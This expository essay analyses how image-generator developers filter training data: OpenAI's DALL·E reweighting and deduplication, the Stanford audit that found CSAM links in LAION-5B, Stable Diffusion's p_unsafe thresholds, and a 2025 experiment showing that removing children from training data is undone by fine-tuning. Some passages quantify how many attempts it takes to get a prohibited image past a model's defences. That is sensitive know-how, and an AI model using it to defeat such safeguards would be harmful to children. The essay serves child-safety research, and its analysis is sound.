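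This is decent evidence that the weights did what OpenAI intended. The linear probe used only the images, so the captions were a fairly independent check. But the word count describes the weighted training data, not the pictures a model generates after training on it. Counting the men and women in generated pictures before and after reweighting would have been a more direct test.

Even a perfect correction would only have restored the bias of the original dataset, in which "a ceo" already meant a man more often than a woman. Choi and colleagues tried to correct the existing bias in a large dataset by comparing it with a small reference dataset that better represented the people they wanted the model to show. In tests on pictures of faces, their method reduced bias by an average of up to 34.6% compared with simpler methods. OpenAI instead used its own unfiltered dataset as the reference, and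 says that correcting the biases already in it was a harder problem outside the scope of this work. In *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* (July 2022), it announced a separate technique to make the model show people of more diverse backgrounds.

### Removing near-duplicates to prevent copying

Filtering by category does not stop a model from reproducing training images, which can infringe copyright or expose private photographs. OpenAI found that predecessors of DALL·E 2 sometimes did this. In a test much like the one for GLIDE, OpenAI used 50,000 prompts from the training set and found a few hundred true copies, less than 1% of the total.

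Almost all the copies were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training set. One was a drawing of a clock that appeared repeatedly with the hands at different hours. Repetition unintentionally gives an image extra weight in training, so OpenAI decided to find groups of similar images and keep only one from each.

OpenAI sorted the images into clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster, because comparing every image with every other would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons. With 1,024 clusters of equal size, this method needs about a thousandth as many. On a small part of the data, it found 85% of the duplicate pairs. It missed the rest because the two images in each pair were in different clusters.

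Building the clusters from a different random sample changes their boundaries. OpenAI therefore repeated the clustering five times and compared each image with the others in all five of its clusters, which raised the figure to 97%.

Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, far more than the filters for sex and violence. OpenAI worried that this would hurt the model, since pictures of the same clock at different hours might help it learn to show the time. It trained one model on the full dataset and another on the deduplicated one, and human judges slightly preferred the second model's pictures.

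OpenAI then repeated the test with the 50,000 prompts and found no copies. It also compared each new picture with the whole training set, in case the model had copied an image other than the prompt's own, and again found none. If the prompts were a random sample of training captions, this result means the true rate is below about 0.006% with 95% confidence. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI offers for its content filters, because OpenAI counted the copies before and after the change. The test doesn't cover prompts that users write themselves, including prompts written to extract a particular picture.

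Reweighting could in principle bring back some of the copying, because giving an image a weight of 4 is like including it four times in the training data, and OpenAI had traced copying to repeated images. OpenAI doesn't say whether the model in its final copying test was also trained with reweighting.

### Looser filters for DALL·E 3

OpenAI ended its 2022 account by saying that better filters could recover some of the harmless images and reduce bias further. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes loosening the broad filters for sexual and violent images and adding narrower filters for subcategories that the company considered especially important, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI writes that it "lowered the threshold" of the broad filters, and the context makes clear that this meant removing fewer images.

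Loosening the filter gave OpenAI more training data and, by its account, reduced the model's bias against drawing women, who had been over-represented in the images that the sexual-content filter removed. A looser filter restores missing pictures of women, with their variety of faces, clothes and settings, whereas reweighting only makes the remaining ones count for more. But it also lets through more borderline material. The card gives no figures for how many images OpenAI recovered, how the balance between men and women changed or how many explicit images remained.

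An early version of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content. It also sometimes turned harmless prompts into suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women. OpenAI doesn't say whether the looser filters contributed, but they may have, since training data with more pictures of women can also contain more sexualised ones. OpenAI added other safeguards, including checks on prompts and on finished images.

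The people in pictures from the early trial tended to be white, young and female. This does not prove that the looser filters had worked, because OpenAI describes DALL·E 3's default biases as similar to those of DALL·E 2. Later results are even harder to trace to the training data, because OpenAI also began to rewrite prompts to specify more diverse people. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that 82% of the doctors and surgeons drawn by OpenAI's model were women. The researchers could not tell whether the data or the model's design explained the differences between the systems they compared, because OpenAI discloses too little about either.

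By 2024, OpenAI was doing most of its effective safety work after the initial training. OpenAI explains in its GPT‑4o system card that data filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context, but that the company still filters graphic sexual material and CSAM out of its image datasets.

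## LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion: filtering an open dataset and an open-weight model

OpenAI kept the training images for GLIDE and DALL·E 2 private, so outsiders could not check what its filters had missed. In 2022 LAION, the non-profit that fine-tuned GLIDE (filtered), published LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned images that anyone could download, search and filter. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on parts of it and released the model's weights. Outsiders could therefore inspect both the data and the model, and in 2023 one of them found CSAM that LAION's filters had let through.

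### From web pages to captioned images

*LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, describes how the dataset was built from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A program searched these pages for images with alt-text, the short description that a website can attach to an image for screen readers and search engines. The alt-text served as the caption. The program downloaded the images and discarded any with a very small file or a caption of fewer than five characters.

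Much alt-text has little to do with the picture, so the last step checked whether the two matched. CLIP turned the image and the caption into lists of numbers, I and T, and the program computed their cosine similarity:

sim(I, T) = (I · T) / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. LAION dropped English pairs scoring below 0.28 and all other pairs scoring below 0.26, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. This step did not screen out harmful images, since a pornographic picture with an accurate caption passes easily.

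LAION did not distribute the images. Each entry in the dataset holds a web address, the caption, the image's dimensions, the similarity score and some other scores. Developers training a model download the images from the original websites. Some of those images disappear over time, which later made it hard to determine how much illegal material the dataset had linked to.

### A score for sexual content

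Another LAION score, p_unsafe, estimates from 0 to 1 how likely an image is to be pornographic or sexualised. It comes from a classifier that, like the filters for GLIDE, works on CLIP features. The classifier marked about 3% of the images, roughly 175 million, as sexual.

LAION left these images in because Schuhmann and colleagues wanted other researchers to be able to study them, and each user could decide what to exclude. They also warned that the scores were too unreliable to produce a truly safe subset, and strongly recommended using the dataset only for academic research. Stability AI, which had helped to fund LAION-5B according to 404 Media, nevertheless used it to train a model that it released to the public.

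LAION did try to remove illegal images before publication, also using CLIP features. According to 404 Media, public chat messages show that LAION's leaders knew CSAM might have entered their datasets. Before the audit, though, LAION did not compare its images with a catalogue of known CSAM, the established method for finding such material.

### Why a hash finds only catalogued material

Child-protection organisations keep these catalogues as lists of hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from files. If a new image's hash is on the list, the image matches one that the organisation has already examined. The person comparing them needs only the hashes and doesn't have to look at the catalogued pictures.

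A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, depends on every bit of the file. Identical files have the same hash, but resizing a picture or saving it again produces a completely different one. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on the visual pattern, so copies with small changes still have similar hashes.

Neither kind of hash recognises what a picture shows, so hash matching misses abuse images that no analyst has catalogued. It produces very few false positives, but its recall depends on how complete the list is. To find new material, a developer needs a classifier, which will mislabel some images.

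### The Stanford audit

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, combined PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes, classifiers and a search for similar images. The researchers began with entries that had high scores for sexual content and checked their links with PhotoDNA, so they did not have to view the pictures.

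The researchers then used the matches to search for material that was not in PhotoDNA's database. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that 27 matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 similar entries. These were only candidates, since most images that CLIP rates as similar to a match may be legal. External child-protection specialists, who can legally examine such images, verified many of the new finds.

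The audit identified 3,226 suspected CSAM entries, according to 404 Media, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them, about 0.000017% of the dataset. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reports that the researchers examined more than 32 million entries and considered 1,008 a significant undercount.

There are good reasons to agree with them. The search covered 32 million entries, only about 0.5% of LAION-5B. These entries were the most likely to contain abusive images, so multiplying the count by 200 would overestimate the total, but the search would have missed any abusive image with a low score for sexual content. It also couldn't check images whose links were dead, some of which earlier developers may have downloaded.

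It is less clear how much these images affected Stable Diffusion. According to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought they probably influenced what image generators could produce, and stressed the renewed harm to real victims, some of whom appeared several times. But a thousand images among billions is a tiny share, and Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. A model can also combine what it has learned from legal pictures of children and of adult sexuality, which is why Thiel advised developers to keep the two out of the same training set. Each further copy of the illegal images harms the child again, which is reason to remove them whatever their effect on the model.

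### Withdrawal and Re-LAION-5B

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day it learned of the report's findings in detail. It complained that it had first heard of them from a journalist one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. An earlier private warning would have let LAION take the links down before the press drew attention to them. Withdrawing the dataset did not remove the copies that people had already downloaded, so LAION asked their owners to delete or clean them.

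LAION released the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had obtained hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) and Thiel. It already had cryptographic hashes of the dataset's images, computed in early 2023 for an unrelated security purpose, so it could compare the two sets without opening any suspect links (LAION, 2024).

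| Source of hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---:|---:|
| C3P | 14 million | 1,129 |
| IWF | 2.2 million | 18 |
| Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All, counting each match once | | 2,236 |

The two organisations' lists of 16.2 million hashes account for at most 1,147 of the 2,236 matches. At least 1,089, nearly half, came only from Thiel's much shorter list. If LAION had checked its dataset against only the two large lists, it would have left those entries in. Thiel's hashes matched so many entries because they came from an investigation of the same dataset, which included a search for pictures that resembled known ones.

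LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound on the links to potential CSAM known to its partners, and argues that the figure refutes claims of many thousands. The number of usable links to those catalogued files may well be lower, since LAION estimates that more than half were dead. But 2,236 is not an upper limit on all the CSAM in the dataset, because LAION matched cryptographic hashes, which miss resized copies of known pictures, and no list contains abuse that nobody has yet reported.

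LAION therefore added a broader filter. For the version called Re-LAION-5B-research, it removed entries that had a p_unsafe above 0.95 and whose text also triggered a filter of keywords recommended by child-protection organisations. This removed about 65 million entries. For every entry that matched a hash, LAION discarded about 29,000 others, nearly all of them presumably lawful. The loss was still small, at 1.1% of the dataset, and billions of entries remain.

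The 0.95 threshold is based on the scores of known cases, the great majority of which were above 0.99. LAION reports that the lowest score among its matches was 0.95, but also that Thiel supplied hashes for 92 images with lower scores. The link between high scores and known abuse may be weaker than it looks, because Thiel searched mainly among high-scoring entries. Uncatalogued abuse that the classifier scores as harmless, or that has an innocent caption, would still pass.

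A second version, Re-LAION-5B-research-safe, also leaves out most legal pornography by excluding every entry scoring above 0.45, about 176 million entries or 3% of the original. Researchers must state their affiliation and agree to conditions before they can download either version.

People with an old copy can clean it by deleting every entry that is missing from the new release. LAION deliberately made this difference tens of millions of entries long, because a list of only the 2,236 matches would have been a directory of suspected abuse images. LAION also removed links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose private information about children. Those pictures were legal, so neither a CSAM catalogue nor a score for sexual content would have identified them.

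### Stable Diffusion 2.0: a threshold of 0.1

A year before the audit, Stability AI used LAION's scores to remove sexual images from its training data. The company trained Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, from scratch on a dataset that, according to the model card, excluded images with a p_unsafe score above 0.1. The company called this threshold conservative.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, the filter would drop an image scored 0.11 even though it had an 89% chance of being harmless. Stability AI's model card doesn't give the number of images removed. Applied to all of LAION-5B, the filter must remove more than 3% of images, since a threshold of 0.45 already removes that share. The share may have been different for the images Stability AI trained on, which were selected for high visual-appeal scores.

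The threshold favoured recall, as OpenAI's had for DALL·E 2. Stability AI had a further reason for caution because it planned to release the weights. According to The Verge, Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, told users that an open model could not have both children and sexual content in it.

Users complained almost at once. Many found that the new model drew people badly, and others missed the earlier model's ability to imitate celebrities and living artists. The filter caused only some of these problems. Version 2.0 also replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP, which had learned different associations between names and pictures. OpenCLIP had been trained on LAION's data without the strict filter, so that part of the system retained knowledge of sexual content.

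When Stability AI released version 2.1 in December 2022, it accepted the complaint about people, explaining that the filter had sharply reduced the number of people in the training data and that users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. Leu and colleagues later measured the same kind of error in other classifiers.

### The relaxed setting in version 2.1

For version 2.1, Stability AI continued training the 2.0 model and raised the filter's threshold from 0.1 to 0.98, so that it removed only images the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. The higher-resolution version received 55,000 more steps at the old threshold and then 155,000 at the new one.

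| Dataset or model | Images excluded | Amount removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | p_unsafe above 0.1 | Not given in the model card |
| Re-LAION-5B-research-safe | p_unsafe above 0.45 | 176 million (3.0%) |
| Re-LAION-5B-research | p_unsafe above 0.95 and suspicious keywords | 65 million (1.1%) |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, final training | p_unsafe above 0.98 | Not given in the model card |

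Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.98 restored all the images scored between those values, from portraits and swimwear to pictures that were probably explicit. An intermediate threshold might have restored most of the portraits with less risk. Stability AI published no comparison of different settings, so the best trade-off is unknown.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues measured the effect of the strict filter. They gave versions 1.4 and 2.0 the same 4,703 prompts from I2P, a public collection of users' prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images, and counted the pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 such pictures (about 17%) and version 2.0 produced 417 (about 9%). The filter reduced the number by slightly less than half, even though its threshold was strict enough to damage the model's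 drawing of people.

Version 2.1 reduced nudity less. In *MACE* (2024), Lu, Wang and colleagues ran the same set of prompts and counted individual body parts. The detector found 743 in pictures from version 1.4 and 586 in those from 2.1, a fall of 21%. Many of these were feet, armpits and bellies, which are hardly sexual. Exposed female breasts fell by a third, from 266 to 177, and genitals from 25 to 11.

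The two studies counted different things, so the gap between a 48% and a 21% reduction is only a rough guide to how much relaxing the threshold weakened the filter's effect. Either figure may also partly reflect the change in text encoder between versions 1.4 and 2.0. Most I2P prompts don't ask for nudity outright, so the tests are better evidence of how often nudity appears in response to suggestive or ambiguous requests than of what a determined user could obtain.

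The filter also did not affect models already in circulation. Thiel reported that people who wanted explicit pictures had largely stayed with version 1.5, which predates the strict filter, and recommended that hosts stop distributing models based on it where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had released version 1.5, removed it from the hosting platform Hugging Face in 2024. By then the model had been public for nearly two years, and anyone who had downloaded it could keep it.

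### What open-weight developers disclose now

Stability AI continued to filter out sexual content. Its paper on Stable Diffusion 3 describes using detection models to remove explicit images before training, but gives no threshold. When the company released a medium-sized version in June 2024, users again mocked its distorted human bodies, and many blamed the filter. Nobody outside the company could test that explanation because the training data was private. Stability AI acknowledged that the release had fallen short of its standards.

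Black Forest Labs, a German company founded by former Stability AI researchers, applies safeguards at more stages of training. In 2025 it released FLUX.1 Kontext dev, an open-weight model for creating and editing images. According to its model card, the company filtered several categories of sexual and other unsuitable content out of the data before the main training, and worked with the IWF to remove known CSAM from the data for later training stages. It then fine-tuned the model several times to suppress abusive images of children and intimate images of people who had not consented.

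For FLUX.2 dev, released in November 2025, Black Forest Labs lists the removal of known CSAM among the measures it took before the main training. This is an improvement, because the main training set is by far the largest and supplies most of what a model learns. However, "known" refers to catalogued material, and the audit of LAION-5B showed how much a catalogue can miss.

The company also supplies filters for prompts and finished images, and its licence requires users to apply such filters or review the images by hand. Only the licence stops users from omitting these filters, but to restore a concept missing from the training data, they must fine-tune the model further.

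Other developers describe their filtering more briefly. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentions an early filter for sexual, violent and otherwise offensive images. Neither Alibaba nor Black Forest Labs gives the share of images removed, the recall or the false positive rate. Outsiders could reconstruct much of what Stable Diffusion 2.0's filter did because the classifier, its threshold and the dataset were all public, but they can't do this for the newer models.

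Friedrich and colleagues found that the share of unsafe images from open-weight models rose even though developers reported filtering their data. Part of the rise may be because newer models follow prompts more closely. LAION argues that openness lets others find and correct a dataset's faults, and its own case supports this. Companies that also collect images from the web may have the same illegal material in their private datasets, where outside researchers like Thiel cannot look for it.

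### A classifier for material that no one has catalogued

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that could catch some of the CSAM that hash matching misses. It estimates whether a previously unseen image is CSAM and separately indicates whether the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI developed it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the main US tipline and gave the company controlled access to data from past cases.

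OpenAI offers the tool free to approved organisations, mainly for handling images that people upload or report. Applicants must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) by ROOST, a non-profit that makes free safety software. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, list the main uses of such classifiers as analysing reports, prioritising cases, identifying victims and filtering uploads. They do not list cleaning training data, although a classifier for unseen images could in principle do that too.

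The published results come from these other uses. OpenAI estimated that, on images uploaded by users, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as much abuse, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), so a flagged image would be about twice as likely to be abusive. At fal, a company that hosts image models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. Another partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

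These figures would not apply to a collection such as LAION-5B, where CSAM is far rarer. Suppose a classifier caught 90% of the abusive images and wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000. If the dataset contained 2,236 abusive images, the classifier would find about 2,000 of them and also flag about 585,000 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 290 would be correct. A developer could discard all the flagged images, as LAION did with its 65 million, but reviewing and reporting them would be a huge task.

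For cleaning data, recall would matter more than precision, and the classifier's recall has a serious weakness. Rodriguez and colleagues report that its main signal caught about 61% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in OpenAI's test. Filtering a training set this way could leave in more than twice as large a share of the abuse images of Black children as of any other group. Other providers may have the same problem, but they don't publish comparable figures.

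Hashes and classifiers make different mistakes, so a developer cleaning a dataset needs both. OpenAI's developer guide, *Build with child safety in mind*, recommends hash lists for known material and classifiers for the rest. NCMEC now also supplies hashes of AI-generated CSAM, which matters because any training set collected from today's web may contain abusive images produced by earlier models.

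## Removing children from training data: the 2025 experiment

Hash lists and classifiers can find abuse images in a training set, but a model may be able to produce such images without having seen any. US law defines CSAM as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Thiel had advised developers to keep legal pictures of children and of adult sexual conduct out of the same training set, because a model can combine the two. One way to follow this advice is to remove the pictures of children. In December 2025 Creţu and colleagues published the first systematic test of whether this works.

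### Combining concepts learned separately

Much of an image model's usefulness comes from its ability to combine concepts that never appeared together in its training data, called compositional generalization. In *Position*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this ability with two harmless concepts. They trained diffusion models on photographs of blonde people and of people in glasses, but included none of blonde people in glasses. Given enough training images, the models could still generate blonde people in glasses.

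Thorn, a non-profit that builds child-protection technology, had already advised developers of open models to keep images of children out of any training set that contains adult sexual content. Its 2024 guide, *Safety by Design for Generative AI*, written with All Tech Is Human, rated the expected impact of this measure as "significant", the higher of its two grades, but warned that cleaning a dataset too heavily could weaken a model for unrelated uses.

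Ten companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, joined the initiative in April 2024 (Polgar, 2024, *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies*). They made a fairly loose shared commitment to address the risk of having children alongside adult sexual content in training data, as quoted in Thorn's *Safety by Design Three Month Progress Report*. Stability AI's *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse* promised more specifically to separate the two. A year and a half later, Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) stated that removing CSAM alone "isn't enough" and that more companies needed measures against concept combination.

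A developer can follow this advice by removing either images of children or sexually explicit images. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children because "under 18" is a narrower and clearer category than "sexually explicit". They also wanted a less drastic filter than that of GLIDE's developers, who had removed all images of people.

### Finding the children

Creţu and colleagues counted any depiction of a person under 18 as an image of a child, including paintings and pictures that show only part of a body. They compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting such images. Some detectors searched the caption for certain words or used a language model to classify it. Others estimated ages from faces or queried a model that can process images about the picture.

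The researchers tested the detectors on hand-labelled samples from two datasets. CC3M contains varied web images with cleaned-up captions, and its sample had 10,000 images of people. LAION-Face contains the images from an earlier LAION dataset in which software had detected a human face, and its sample had 2,000 images. The table shows the detector with the highest recall for each kind of input, and the one the researchers finally used.

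| Detector | CC3M: recall | CC3M: false positive rate | LAION-Face: recall | LAION-Face: false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best using captions only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Best using images only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Best using both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |
| Used to filter the training data | 93.9% | 35.0% | 87.3% | 18.1% |

On CC3M, a small gain in recall came with many more false positives. The question-answering model, given both image and caption, caught 89.8% of the child images at a false positive rate of 13.0%. Adding a long list of words for children raised recall to 93.9% and the false positive rate to 35.0%. The list matched letters inside longer words, so it could flag a caption about a "celebration" because the word contains "brat". In the sample, the list caught about 70 more child images and wrongly flagged about 1,800 more of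 the others, or 26 for each additional child image caught.

The researchers could not use the best detector on LAION-Face because it relied on commercial services, and labeling the whole dataset would have taken nearly 12,000 days and cost about $23,400. They instead used the CC3M detector, which took nine days on eight powerful processors but missed about one in eight images of children.

The filter removed 27% of each dataset. The researchers estimated that at least 9,800 child images remained in CC3M and about 519,000 in LAION-Face. These figures imply the share of child images fell from about 7% to 0.6% in CC3M and from 12% to 2% in LAION-Face. The best of these detectors would leave millions of child images in a collection of billions.

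### How the researchers measured difficulty

For each dataset, Creţu and colleagues trained one model on all the images and another on those left after filtering. Both models used the architecture of the first Stable Diffusion models, started from the same parameters and received their training images in the same order. This isolates the effect of the filter much better than comparing the two small GLIDE models did. Like most developers, the researchers used an already trained text encoder, so the filter did not affect what the encoder had learned about words for children.

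The researchers could not legally or ethically test the models on CSAM, so they used "a child wearing glasses" as a stand-in. They reasoned that glasses, like nudity, can change how recognisable a person is and whether a viewer perceives a child, but that pictures of children in glasses harm no one. They generated 2,400 pictures in the main experiments and recruited 1,135 people online to rate them. At least three people rated each picture on a scale from −3 (very confident that it did not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). A rating of 1 or more counted as a success.

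The researchers borrowed their measure of difficulty from cryptography, where a system's security can be defined by an attacker's chance of winning a game. Here the attacker wins if the model produces the wanted picture. Let r be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − r, and the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The difficulty, Q, is the smallest whole number n for which

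1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Suppose one attempt in four succeeds, so r = 0.25. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94.4%, which is just too low. Eleven attempts raise it to 95.8%, so Q = 11.

Creţu and colleagues also turn the measure into a safety target. If altering the model takes time t₁ and each attempt takes time t₂, a developer would want

t₁ + t₂ · Q ≥ t_max

where t_max is some very long time, such as 20 years. At ten seconds per attempt and with no alteration of the model, 20 years allows about 63 million attempts. When r is small, Q is roughly 3/r, so r would have to be no more than about one in 21 million.

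### What the filtered models drew

The filtered models came nowhere near that target. The researchers prompted the models in two ways. With the less effective method, Q was 12 for the filtered CC3M model and 9 for the filtered LAION-Face model. With the more effective one, Q was 9 and 7. A Q of 12 means between 22% and 24% of attempts succeeded, and a Q of 9 means between 28% and 31% did.

Raters were significantly less confident that the filtered models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses. With the first approach, their confidence was more than two points lower on the seven-point scale. But a user needed only a few more attempts to make up for this drop.

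The filter changed the apparent age of the children much more. With differences in style and quality adjusted for, raters judged the children drawn by the filtered models to be 7.9 years older on CC3M and 7.3 years older on LAION-Face. The table gives the unadjusted averages for pictures that raters had accepted as showing a child wearing glasses.

| Model | CC3M: average perceived age | LAION-Face: average perceived age |
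|---|---:|---:|
| Unfiltered | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, then fine-tuned | 11.3 | 9.9 |

The headline figures for Q don't reflect this change, because pictures of a 16-year-old and a six-year-old both count as successes. The filter therefore weakened the models' ability to draw young children more than the 12 and 9 attempts suggest. It still fell well short of the goal, since the legal definition of CSAM covers everyone under 18.

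### Fine-tuning and a test of perfect filtering

Fine-tuning undid most of the filter's effect. After fine-tuning on pictures of children, the filtered CC3M model needed only one more attempt than the unfiltered model, and the filtered LAION-Face model needed no extra attempts. The generated children still looked older than those from the unfiltered models, but only by about three years. The fine-tuning used ordinary pictures, so repeating it would not require illegal material.

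The researchers also adapted models to draw particular children. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models in whether the pictures showed a child wearing glasses or whether raters recognised the child. This test used only three children and five raters from the research team, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result matters because many victims are real children whose photographs someone has misused. IWF (2026) describes how offenders can also fine-tune models on photographs of past abuse, which harms the survivors again.

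These filters may have been too leaky to show whether a perfect one would resist fine-tuning. Creţu and colleagues tested this with Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022. Stable Diffusion 1.4 is older than the character, so no part of the model, including its text encoder, could have learned from pictures of Sprigatito, just as if a perfect filter had removed them from the training data.

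The researchers could not get the unaltered model to draw Sprigatito in roughly a hundred attempts. After they fine-tuned it on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 generated pictures showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The name contains the Spanish word for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so they repeated the test with the letters scrambled. This time one of the researchers judged 85 of 100 pictures successful.

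Perfect filtering worked as intended until the model was fine-tuned, after which it gave almost no protection. Even without fine-tuning, a hundred failed attempts to generate the concept can't rule out a success rate of up to about 3%. A cartoon cat differs from a child in many ways, but the same mechanism plausibly applies to both. Filtering removes one concept but leaves the model's broad knowledge of shapes, light and bodies, so fine-tuning only has to supply what is missing.

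Researchers are looking for ways to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. Kale and colleagues point out that many of these methods require a developer to train the model on the task it should resist, which is illegal for CSAM. Ideally, people could fine-tune a model on pictures of children or on adult sexual content, but not on both together. Kale and colleagues describe this as largely unexplored.

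### Playgrounds, mothers and women

Filtering out pictures of children also removed everything else in those pictures. To test the effect, Creţu and colleagues generated 50 pictures with each model for each of the prompts "playground", "mother" and "woman".

The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at generating playgrounds. Raters' confidence that its images showed one fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale. The filtered CC3M model showed no significant change. The difference is probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures mostly belong to children. More than half of CC3M's images show no people at all, so many pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained after filtering.

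Pictures of mothers changed differently. After filtering, raters judged the oldest person to be 12.5 years older on CC3M and 8.8 years older on LAION-Face, probably because the filter removed pictures of mothers with young children and kept those of older women. The filtered CC3M model also produced recognisable pictures of mothers more reliably, perhaps because a picture of one adult is simpler to learn than a picture of a family.

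Neither filter made it harder for the models to draw women, but the filtered LAION-Face model more often drew them as paintings or other artwork than as photographs. The researchers also noticed more head coverings in the pictures of mothers but did not measure this. A standard measure of overall image quality showed few significant changes, so a developer who relied on it alone would probably miss these effects.

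A more precise filter helped only partly. For LAION-Face, the researchers tried a detector with a false positive rate of 7.8% instead of 18.1%, though its recall was about one point lower. Mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like artworks, but playgrounds remained hard to draw. On CC3M, a similar change created new problems, including worse playgrounds. Some of the damage therefore comes from removing children at all, which a better detector can't prevent.

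Reweighting, OpenAI's remedy for a similar imbalance in DALL·E 2, would be risky here because it would also give extra weight to images of children that the filter missed.

### How far the results carry over

The researchers' models were small by commercial standards. They were trained on 2.3 million and 34 million images, compared with billions for Stable Diffusion, and produced images only 256 pixels wide. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to work even less well at a larger scale, since more images of children would get past the filter and larger models are better at combining concepts. They cite as support the lower number of attempts needed on LAION-Face, the larger dataset.

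That comparison leaves the effect of dataset size uncertain, because LAION-Face and CC3M differ in other ways. The filter caught a smaller proportion of the child images in LAION-Face, and the share of child images left after filtering was more than three times as high as in CC3M. LAION-Face also consists entirely of pictures with faces. Any of these differences could explain why the model trained on the filtered LAION-Face needed fewer attempts. If the share of child images matters more than their number, as Friedrich and colleagues found, a larger dataset with the same share might not be much worse.

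The architecture dates from 2022, and newer models follow prompts more closely. The researchers chose it partly because offenders use it. They expect similar results from newer designs because the filter acts on the data, but they did not train any.

Glasses may be a poor stand-in for sexual content. They are a small addition to a face, and pictures of people wearing them are common. Sexual content involves the whole body, and the experiment covered only pictures with faces. Combining children with sexual content may therefore be harder for a model than combining children with glasses. Some of the child images that the filter missed probably also showed glasses, so the models may have learned the combination from those images. The experiment by Kale and colleagues excluded such examples but also used glasses.

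These doubts make the exact figures a poor guide to how easily a commercial model could produce CSAM. The evidence on detection is firmer, because it doesn't depend on the stand-in. None of the detectors found every child, and the best ones discarded many harmless images. Removing, say, 99.9% of child images might still leave too few for a model to learn from. Kale and colleagues list this as an open problem. Creţu and colleagues suggest finding out which images contribute most to the ability and improving detection of those, since a child in the distance may teach a model very little.

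### The case for filtering behind a closed service

Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering children out of training data gives limited protection to closed-weight models and none to open-weight ones. The finding on open-weight models raises doubts about Thorn's advice, which was addressed to developers of open models.

Defenders of filtering have a better case for closed-weight models. The fine-tuning results don't apply to these models unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service, as some do. Where fine-tuning isn't available, the relevant results are the 7 to 12 attempts and the higher apparent ages. The experiment tested training-data filtering alone, whereas a closed service can also check every prompt and picture.

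Training-data filtering could reinforce a service's other checks. Suppose half of all attempts would succeed with an unfiltered model and a quarter with a filtered one, and the other checks stop 95% of the successful pictures. The chance of success per attempt falls to 2.5% for the unfiltered model and 1.25% for the filtered one. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a user would need 119 attempts with the first model and 239 with the second. Halving the model's success rate roughly doubles the number of attempts needed, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice and suspend the account.

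The calculation assumes that the checks work equally well on both models' pictures, but an output filter could recognise a seven-year-old as a child more reliably than a 15-year-old. Creţu and colleagues note that determined offenders can also spread their attempts over several accounts. They did not test filtering combined with other defences and recommend that others do so.

Filtering might also prevent a model from producing abusive images in response to innocent prompts. Thorn expects separating children from adult sexual content to make this less likely. The experiment provides little evidence on this, because every prompt in its main tests asked for the stand-in. A company worried about ordinary users receiving illegal pictures they never requested could still find this possible benefit a good enough reason to filter.

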